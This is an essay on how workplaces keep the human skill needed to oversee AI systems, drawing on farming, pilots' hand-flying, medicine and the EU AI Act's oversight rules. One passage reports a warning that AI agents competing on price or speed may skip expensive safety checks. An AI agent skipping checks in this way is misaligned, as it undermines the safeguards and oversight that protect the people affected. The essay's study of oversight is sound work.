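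Farm owners also lose money when they miss errors. An employee who approves an AI system's unfair rejection may lose nothing, at least until somebody complains. If people let checks lapse even when their own money is at stake, others with less to lose will probably do so too, although professional pride and the fear of being sued can partly substitute for ownership.

AI also takes over more of the thinking than the farm tools do. The Swedish farmer and adviser who saw thin wheat on a satellite image had to think of the possible causes, road salt and the straw truck, themselves. A language model could supply a fluent explanation along with the image. The person checking it would have to judge that explanation and would get less practice at forming their own. AI agents also give users far more to judge, because they carry out intermediate steps faster than users can properly review them.

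Overseers of AI may be unable to trace how it reached a conclusion. A farmer can at least ask a software company to explain how its fertiliser program works. Wood and Rebera argue that even the developers of large neural networks cannot fully see how an input leads to an output. This matters most when overseers also cannot check the output against the real world, as with a prediction about a job applicant.

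Finally, one model may serve thousands of workplaces. A farmer in Warangal could learn from a neighbour whose seed did better, but two offices that compare answers from the same model may not notice an error they share. However, developers can correct a shared error for everyone at once. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which somebody corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers look for problems across many outputs and redesign or retrain the system. Systemic oversight could find errors that no individual user would notice. But Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop if companies train new models on the responses of inattentive users, much as detection software may miss mild mastitis if it is trained on the judgments of farmers who overlook it.

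Most of these differences suggest that overseeing AI is harder than overseeing a fertiliser spreader. So the comparison with farming probably does not exaggerate the danger, but it cannot show that the danger is real, because the evidence of declining skill on farms is weak.

### If the AI is better than the expert

One objection is that experts' loss of skill may matter little if AI outperforms them. GPT-4 alone scored higher on difficult medical cases than physicians who had access to it. Doctors in Poland found fewer growths when working without AI, but this may not harm patients if the AI is always on and more than makes up the difference. In mathematics, Kelly and colleagues mention a formal proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and a computer can check every step of such a proof without local knowledge.

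Overseers can even make a superior AI worse. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the overseer wrongly changes. If all errors are equally costly, oversight improves the results only when

c × e > f × (1 − e)

If an AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, an overseer who corrects 30 percent of its errors can spoil up to one right answer in 30 without adding more errors than they remove. If the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, the limit is about one in 330. People who go by general impressions will struggle to stay within that limit, but someone who steps in only on finding a definite fact that contradicts the output, such as another patient's name on the scan, could do so easily.

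The objection is right that a very good AI leaves less for general expertise to add. But somebody still has to establish that the AI is better, and check again when the version changes. In Bavaria, that took technicians who could examine an udder. A few skilled people might be enough to measure average performance while everyone else's skills faded, but they would be little help to a patient whose case was an exception, unless one of them happened to see it.

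### Letting another AI do the checking

A second AI could check the first without getting tired, and could look at every case, including those a busy person would skip. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro in this way to grade the models' answers. When Claude Fable 5.2 audited the answers Gemini had marked wrong, it flagged only about 3 percent as possibly right. But the audit did not cover wrong answers that Gemini might have marked right. Gemini also had the correct answers to compare with, which an AI that checks fertiliser plans or diagnoses usually lacks.

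Two models may also fail on the same cases. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and the other three versions caused very few errors. Among sets that at least three models failed, the version with the most failures accounted for 61 percent of them on average, compared with the 43 percent expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random version.

Even a mediocre human overseer can be useful if their blind spots differ from those of the AIs they oversee. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a second AI catches 90 percent of those it does not share. If they share none, five errors remain. If they share half, 27 or 28 remain. A person who catches 30 percent of the remaining errors removes one or two in the first case and about eight in the second. Overseers who learned the work from the same AI may share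 its blind spots.

Wood and Rebera accept that a machine is sometimes the right overseer, but argue that people can respond to situations in ways that nobody can reduce to rules. If anyone could write this ability down, they reason, developers would probably have programmed it into the system already. This argument is unconvincing against learned systems, which pick up patterns that no programmer wrote down. A better argument against using a second AI as the overseer is that it often works from the same records as the first, so if neither has information about the straw truck, both may identify the salt as the cause.

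### New skills for old

Losing a skill may not matter if people acquire a better one. A programmer who writes little code by hand may become very good at designing tests, which can catch errors that someone reading the code would miss. But new skills protect against subtle failures only if they expose the errors that the old skills would have caught, or if those errors no longer happen. The programmer also still has to understand what users need the software to do, because tests won't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of.

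Combining old and new skills seems better than choosing between them. Bosschaert describes the "cyborg farmer", who uses both digital data and direct observation, but fears that farmers will come to see this as an outdated compromise. Whether they do probably depends on how often walking through the field reveals something the data missed. If that happens once in ten years, few farmers will keep walking their fields, even if that one discovery would have justified all the walks.

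### What someone who knows the case can add

People familiar with a case know facts that nobody recorded. The farmer remembered the straw truck, and Simon knew which two of his cows were merely lazy. This advantage will shrink as organisations record more. A camera at the gate would have filmed the truck, but someone would still have had to suspect that trucks were relevant.

A model may not use a fact it has been given. In about 8 percent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model had answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, some models gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed its key condition. A similar error on a farm would be to recommend the usual dose just after the owner had explained why the field was unusual, though the owner would be well placed to notice the mistake.

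Someone close to the case may also know what the people affected want. Bosschaert notes that farming often has no single best choice, and that farmers' preferences can conflict with a program's advice. A patient may prefer a less effective treatment that lets her stay at home. In Wood and Rebera's military example, a targeting system correctly identifies enemy fighters whom soldiers may lawfully attack, but does not account for moral reasons not to attack them.

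It is often better to ask people what they want than to rely on expertise, and an AI can ask too. An experienced doctor can be wrong about what a patient wants, and in Warangal the women who handled the cotton plants rarely had a say in choosing the seed.

### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, which include software that sifts CVs. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the provision, states that people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. Providers, the companies that supply the systems, have to enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

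- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it, for example with a stop button

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

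These provisions are most specific about the power to act. The understanding Article 14 requires is mainly of the machine. Knowledge of the patient or job applicant is covered only by the general word "competence" in Article 26. Neither article specifies how organisations should maintain that competence or requires them to test whether overseers catch errors. Remaining aware of automation bias is also easier than resisting it. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks barely address whether people can realistically meet such demands at each decision.

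An employer cannot avoid the high-risk rules by having a person approve the software's choices. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary, the Commission's guidance keeps such software in the high-risk class whether or not a person takes part in the decision.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by certain EU product laws. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a more general duty on companies, which previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient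 AI literacy and now have to take measures to support its development.

Most farm software will probably fall outside the high-risk rules. A program that only optimises performance does not count as having a safety function, and this seems to describe a fertiliser planner. Milking robots would presumably come under the separate EU rules for machinery, which the Commission must align with the high-risk requirements by August 2028.

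A draft European standard on human oversight may eventually make the oversight duties more specific. The German standards body DIN published its edition as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which was open for public comment until 7 October. For now, organisations have to work out for themselves how to keep their overseers competent.

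## Practices that have kept expertise alive

Farmers, pilots and doctors have found or proposed several ways to keep up the skills needed for oversight. Much of the evidence is hard to interpret because it comes from people who were already good at their work. A farmer who walks through her herd every morning may be skilled because of the walk, or she may walk because she already knows what to look for. To find out, researchers would have to compare her with similar farmers who skip the walk, which they have rarely done.

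| Practice | Step it mainly protects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Walking the herd before reading the screen | Looking | Interviews with skilled users |
| Weighing loads, checking maps in the field | Recognising | Practitioners' advice |
| Tinkering, neighbours, independent advisers | Recognising and acting | Case studies of users |
| Farmer-run strip trials | Recognising | Tests of the trials' precision, not of farmers' skill |
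| Farmer field schools | Recognising and acting | Comparisons of participants with other farmers |
| Hand-flying | Recognising and acting | Comparison of pilots with more and less practice |
| Scheduled unassisted cases | Recognising | Conflicting hospital studies |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Recognising | Experiments on related methods |
| Planted errors | Looking | Tests that measure how many errors people catch |
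| Apprenticeship on real tasks | Recognising | One field study and short experiments |

### Walking, weighing and checking the map

Some Swedish owners of milking robots expect that walking through the herd will let them spot a sick cow before the robot does. One adviser told Lundström and Lindblom that farmers need firm routines, because "otherwise you can easily spend all your time at the computer".

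Swedish herds milked by robots once often produced less milk than conventional herds, but they no longer do. An adviser's explanation was that the first buyers had been, with a bit of exaggeration, "tech freaks who didn't like cows", and that farmers with an interest in animals had since bought robots too. This fits the idea that attentive owners do better. But the robots have also become more reliable, and nobody has compared farmers who walk among their cows first with farmers who read the screen first.

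The walk takes some of the time the robot saves. It can also lapse without anyone noticing if a busy farmer starts going into the shed only to fetch the cows on the list, because he is still among his animals every day and may feel that he is checking them.

Crop farmers can check a yield monitor by weighing some of the grain. Jeremy Wilson, who farms 1,200 acres in Illinois and works for a precision-farming consultancy, told the trade magazine Precision Farming Dealer that such checks can take five minutes. He also tests moisture with a handheld meter and digs up a few kernels at planting to see whether the planter is sowing as many as it reports. He would recalibrate the monitor when the maize gets wetter or drier, or when yields suddenly drop from about 175 bushels an acre to 120.

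Wilson doubted that more than 10 percent of farmers did everything necessary to confirm that their data were good. This is only his estimate, but farmers have a clear reason to skip the checks, which can mean stopping a combine in the middle of harvest. Going without yield monitors may be wiser than collecting maps nobody has checked. Aaron Ault, a farmer and research engineer at Purdue University, knew of a 30,000-acre farm that used none, largely because it could not stop all its combines to calibrate them.

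A farmer can find errors that weighing cannot reveal, such as gravel in the wrong place on a yield map, by walking the field with the map and looking for the cause of each weak patch. This works only if the map still contains its odd features. When Marchant, Rudolph and colleagues (2019) cleaned yield data from British farms for *Establishing the precision and robustness of farmers' crop experiments*, they removed readings that seemed implausible for the field and adjusted the cut-offs until the maps looked realistic. They had good reasons to do this, but a farmer who cleans a map until it matches his expectations removes the unexpected features he would need to investigate.

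Part of this check does not need local knowledge. Marchant and colleagues shifted the data by up to 30 seconds in either direction and kept the shift at which neighbouring strips, harvested in opposite directions, matched most closely. This would probably correct the position of much of the gravel in the data.

### Trials on the farm

A farmer who spreads the recommended dose on the whole field cannot tell from the harvest whether another dose would have done better. A strip with no fertiliser, or with a different dose, provides a comparison and restores the feedback people need to recognise a bad recommendation.

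Marchant and colleagues examined how precise such trials can be, using six experiments on British arable fields. When farmers applied one treatment per strip and repeated each treatment on several strips, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the estimated effect) could be below 0.1 tonnes per hectare, or below 0.05 when the treatment also varied along each strip. A trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of about 2.8 standard errors, so these designs could detect differences of 0.28 and 0.14 tonnes per hectare, which are 3.5 percent and just under 2 percent of an 8-tonne crop. A cotton grower in Warangal with two acres could not have come close to this precision.

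The simplest trial design, which splits the field in half, is the least reliable, because one half may have better soil. More precise layouts disrupt work at busy times of year, and farmers usually need help to analyse the results. Standard methods of analysis can make the results look more certain than they are, because yields tend to be more alike along a combine's track than across it.

A farmer can also apply a good result too widely. Marchant and colleagues cite research in which the best nitrogen dose for wheat varied by more than 100 kilograms per hectare within a four-hectare area. A miscalibrated yield monitor can still show which of two treatments did better if its error is the same on every strip. If it reads 10 percent high throughout, it exaggerates the difference between them by 10 percent.

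Farmers can learn a lot from a well-designed trial, but Marchant and colleagues did not test whether farmers who run trials become better at spotting bad advice.

### Tinkering and learning from others

Farmers who tinker with a machine's settings get practice in changing what it does and can learn from the results. In *Deliberative assembling*, Higgins, van der Velden and colleagues (2023) studied how farmers in Australia, the Netherlands and France made precision agriculture workable. They describe three forms of tinkering: disconnection, trial and error, and compromises between farmers' own routines and what the technology required.

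Tinkering takes time, and a farmer who changes two settings at once may not know which one helped. Tinkering can also remove a safeguard. One Swedish robot owner said that he and his colleagues could "shut off a lot of things" to avoid alarms. This probably made the nights easier, but it also meant that nobody could check whether those alarms would have pointed to a real problem.

Most of the farmers in the three countries had some help from agronomists, advisers, machinery dealers or discussion groups, and Higgins and colleagues consider this support critical to making the technology work. A neighbour may recognise a problem the farmer has never seen, and an adviser who doesn't sell fertiliser has less reason to approve a high dose. Good independent advice costs money, though, and farmers had to reconcile their dependence on commercial advice with their own priorities.

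Outside help can also leave knowledge of the fields with the adviser rather than the farmer, as may happen to the arable farmer with an agronomist of forty years. A discussion group is a weaker check if all its members use the same software. These studies show how capable users manage, but they cannot show that tinkering or advice prevents skills from fading.

### Farmer field schools

In a farmer field school, farmers meet regularly in a field during the growing season. A facilitator helps them observe the crop and its pests, and they often compare plots they have treated differently. Many of these schools teach pest control and aim to help farmers recognise when spraying is unnecessary, which could interrupt the vicious circle that Vandeman described.

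Researchers have evaluated field schools more thoroughly than any other practice here. Waddington, Snilstveit and colleagues (2014), in *Farmer Field Schools for Improving Farming Practices and Farmer Outcomes*, reviewed 92 evaluations from low- and middle-income countries, though only 15 were of sufficient quality. Participants knew more about good practices and used more of them. Their yields rose by 13 percent on average, and those in schools that taught pest management used 17 percent less pesticide.

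Earlier researchers had disagreed sharply about farmer field schools. In *Farmer field schools*, a presentation of the review, Waddington, Snilstveit and colleagues (2013) quoted two 2004 papers, one reporting "remarkable, widespread and lasting developmental impacts" and the other finding "no significant impacts on the performance of graduates and their neighbours". Programme size may explain some of the difference, since virtually all the favourable evidence comes from smaller programmes, according to 3ie's *Farmer field schools can improve yields, raise incomes and reduce pesticide use*.

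The schools depend on skilled facilitators, who are expensive to train and, as Waddington and White point out in a summary of the research, difficult to keep once a pilot programme ends. Waddington and White also report that the benefits have rarely spread to neighbours, because people have to learn the methods through hands-on experience. One would expect this of tacit knowledge, since a neighbour can copy a farmer's choice of seed but not the ability to judge whether there are enough harmful insects to justify spraying.

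These evaluations are good evidence that adults can acquire practical judgement through organised practice, but weaker evidence that such practice preserves it, because the schools mostly taught farmers something new and did not ask them to oversee a machine.

### Hand-flying for airline pilots

Aviation has some of the most developed guidance on keeping up manual skills. *Flightpath Management* (2022), published by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, at least periodically, and potentially entire flights. The captain should decide when this is sensible, considering the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless an airline has validated evidence for them.

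This advice is not binding, but the FAA's training rules require pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand. One is flying without reliable airspeed readings, which brought most pilots close to a stall in the simulator study by Casner and colleagues. The FAA also warns that many of the required exercises may not reveal pilots' true skill because pilots know them so well. It suggests unexpected ones, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. This is sensible, since steering was the skill that pilots in that study had kept best.

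The best evidence that practice matters comes from an experiment by Haslbeck and Hoermann, which the regional aviation safety group RASG-PA describes in *Manual Flight Operations* (2024). In a simulator, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach using only basic instrument readings. Short-haul pilots, who take off and land more often, flew more accurately than long-haul pilots. Daily practice and the time since flight school seemed to matter more than total flying hours. However, the researchers did not assign pilots to short or long routes, so other differences could have contributed. They also measured flying accuracy, not whether pilots noticed an automated system's mistakes.

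Skills may return quickly after a break. RASG-PA cites a review by Puentes in which pilots regained up to 75 percent of their proficiency in as little as five minutes of practice. This is encouraging for a pilot returning from leave, but a pilot whose instruments fail has to respond without time to practice.

Hand-flying increases the crew's workload and leaves more room for small errors. At three large airlines, pilots flew by hand for less than five minutes of an average flight. RASG-PA credits automation with reducing fatal accidents and does not want airlines to give it up.

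Fear of getting into trouble can discourage pilots from practising flying by hand. *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), from the trade publisher Halldale, reports a survey of more than 20 airlines by Sunjoo Advani, who runs an aviation consultancy. Airlines monitor flight data for unusual movements, and respondents said pilots avoided flying by hand because they did not want to show up in the records. Many airlines discouraged or prohibited hand-flying on passenger flights. Less experienced pilots also practised less than experienced ones, although they presumably needed it more. RASG-PA recommends that airlines accept more variation in the data while a pilot is practising.

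### Unassisted cases and first judgements

Hospitals could schedule some procedures without AI so that doctors keep practising, but the colonoscopy studies suggest that this may not be enough. The Polish doctors kept doing unassisted procedures and still seemed to get worse at them, though the doctors studied by Okumura and colleagues did not. Neither study randomly assigned doctors to do more or fewer unassisted procedures, so nobody knows whether these procedures help or how many are necessary.

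Some of the loss falls on patients, who miss whatever benefit the AI would have given them. For an X-ray or a written case, the doctor can avoid this by recording a judgement before looking at the AI's answer. This is harder during a colonoscopy, because the camera keeps moving and the doctor may not see the same fold of bowel again.

Trainees also need to know which tasks to do without AI. For medical training, Tsim and colleagues propose sorting tasks by how much the learner and the AI can each contribute. Their "Non-Negotiable" category is for tasks that learners should do with human experts, either because AI cannot supply the judgement or because learners would learn too little if they used it. A supervisor should probably sort the tasks at first, because trainees may not be good at it. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95 percent overestimated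 their own performance. Nobody has tested whether sorting tasks this way preserves skill.

Recording a first judgement could also preserve people's doubts. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who could ask an AI were less willing to withhold judgement, even when its advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. A reviewer who writes "I don't know" before consulting the AI at least has a record of having been unsure.

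Whether it helps to make a judgment before consulting the AI probably depends on what the reviewer knows. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people recruited online to estimate the probability of each answer to difficult questions before and after talking to GPT-4, which was right about 75 percent of the time. Because everyone judged first, the experiment could not isolate the effect of doing so. Half also read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation, which made people more accurate when the AI was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

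In a second experiment, people researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study with more hopeful results, and concluded that its participants probably did well partly because they had knowledge the AI lacked. A first judgement is therefore likely to be most useful from someone with such knowledge, like the farmer who remembered the straw truck. People who know little about the case can only guess, and busy people who know a lot may also guess to get to the AI's answer sooner.

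### Planted errors

An organisation can plant errors in the AI's output and count how many its reviewers catch. This gives reviewers a reason to keep looking even when the AI is usually right. Because the organisation knows how many errors it planted, it can also work out what share of them reviewers miss, which it cannot do from a record of ordinary corrections.

In the *EduPanel* experiment, experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors overall and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the AI's correct ratings. The second figure matters because a reviewer could catch every error by objecting to everything. The experiment measured error detection once and did not test whether planted errors keep people alert or skilled over time.

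Someone has to invent convincing errors to plant, then remove every one before it harms a patient or customer. If the planted errors are too obvious, reviewers will seem more skilled than they are. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the style of the planted errors, which is a different skill from finding real ones.

### Keeping beginners on real tasks

The vineyard cooperative in Piedmont started beginners on spring thinning and left winter pruning until later. Such apprenticeships help newcomers learn to recognise errors. The programmers who worked without AI also learned more about an unfamiliar library, but that trial lasted only an afternoon. None of these studies followed apprentices with and without AI for years.

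Beginners work slowly and take up an experienced person's time. The arrangement also breaks down easily, because the simple, low-risk tasks that suit a beginner are often the first ones a firm gives to AI.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind describe a framework for AI agents that divide up a job and assign the parts to other agents or to people. They suggest that such a system might occasionally give people work that an AI would otherwise have done, purely to maintain their skills. It could also require experts to write down their reasons or imagine in advance how a decision might go wrong.

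For junior staff, Tomašev and colleagues want the system to aim for training as well as efficiency. It would track each person's progress and assign tasks slightly beyond their current ability. An AI could provide a template at first and gradually withdraw this help. They prefer this to having juniors watch an AI work, which is consistent with the results of Kessel and Wickens's tracking experiment.

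They propose this but do not report testing it. One difficulty is measuring progress. If the system scores juniors by how often they agree with the AI, they will also learn the AI's mistakes.

Another problem is deciding which work people should check closely. To avoid tiring them with constant requests, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that low-stakes or low-uncertainty tasks should proceed without interruption, and that the system should require a justification when it is more uncertain. But an AI can fail in subtle ways when it is not uncertain at all, and the same researchers note that current models tend to be overconfident when they are wrong. Choosing some of the cases for human attention at random would be safer.

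### What ten hours a week would buy

Suppose a team spends 20 hours a week reviewing 200 AI-handled cases, at six minutes each, and then decides to do 10 percent of them unaided. At 30 minutes each, those 20 cases take 10 hours. Comparing the team's answers with the AI's takes about as long as the reviews it replaces, so the total workload rises by half, to 30 hours a week.

The team should choose the 20 cases at random and keep the AI's answers hidden until someone has recorded a judgement. When the two disagree, a third person who does not know which answer came from the AI should decide between them. To learn whether the practice is worth the time, the team should measure:

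- how accurate its members are on the unaided cases, and whether this changes over time
- what share of planted errors they catch in the other 180 cases
- how many correct AI answers they wrongly change
- how often the AI is wrong, and what a missed error costs

Unaided accuracy alone is not enough, because it does not measure automation bias. The random cases also give a useful estimate of the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of 1,000 such cases over a year, its true error rate is probably between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent.

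The team also needs a baseline for these results, because it could spend the 10 hours differently. Suppose the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, and reviewers catch 50 percent of its errors with regular practice but only 40 percent without it. The 180 reviewed cases contain nine errors on average, so practice helps the team catch 0.9 more of them a week. The 20 unaided cases contain one more error. An ordinary review would have a 40 percent chance of catching it, so comparing the unaided answers with the AI's adds at most 0.6. In total, the team catches 0.9 to 1.5 more errors a week.

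The team could instead spend the 10 hours giving 100 cases a second review. Those cases would contain five errors, of which the first reviewer would miss three. A second reviewer who caught 40 percent of those three would find 1.2. On these invented figures, the two options are about equally good, and each extra error caught through practice takes roughly seven to eleven hours of work. That much time is far easier to justify for a missed cancer than for a misfiled invoice.

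Second reviews help immediately, while practice may take years to make a difference. On the other hand, second reviewers may overlook the same things as the first, and they will catch fewer errors if everyone's skill is fading. The team could randomly assign half its members to unaided cases and the other half to second reviews, then compare how many planted errors each group catches. The number of planted errors needed in each group is

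n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. For 50 and 40 percent, n is about 384. With five planted errors a week in each group, this would take 77 weeks, and longer in practice because each person's results tend to be alike. Several teams would have to pool their results to get an answer in reasonable time. They should also test different amounts of practice, since 10 percent may be too little, as it was in the simple practice model.

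### Who pays

An employer pays for practice now, but most of the benefit comes later and some of it goes to other people. Patients and clients benefit if reviewers catch more errors. If a trained reviewer leaves, as the accounting firm's one up-to-date employee did, the next employer benefits too. Each employer would therefore do better to hire people who learned the work elsewhere. If they all do this, there will eventually be no trained people to hire, which is roughly the problem the owners of milking robots described.

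Competition makes this worse. A firm that does a tenth of its cases by hand has higher costs than a rival that does none, and customers may not notice any difference in quality for years. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents competing on price or speed may also skip expensive checks. They propose mandatory checks, which they call "safety floors", for tasks such as making financial transactions or handling health data. They also worry that only some users might be able to afford safety.

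A similar rule could require practice. The FAA requires pilots at every airline under its training rules to practise certain manoeuvres, so no airline can undercut the others by dropping them. But organisations could easily satisfy a rule that only counts hours by assigning undemanding work. Requiring them to test how many errors their reviewers catch would be harder to evade, though also harder to administer.

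Staff shortages can end a practice even when everyone believes in it, because work without automation is easy to cancel when someone is ill. One Swedish farmer valued his robot because "if all the staff leave", he could keep going for a while. A farmer in that position has good reason to be grateful for the robot, but also has less time to walk through the herd and nobody to teach.

Gaube and colleagues argue that maintaining the expertise needed for oversight requires deliberate investment, and that people need to discuss where to invest. Few organisations have the resources to preserve every skill that AI might replace. They could sensibly start with the skills needed to catch serious errors that no other check would find. On an arable farm, that probably means knowing why each field varies, since a computer can safely do the arithmetic for the fertiliser dose.
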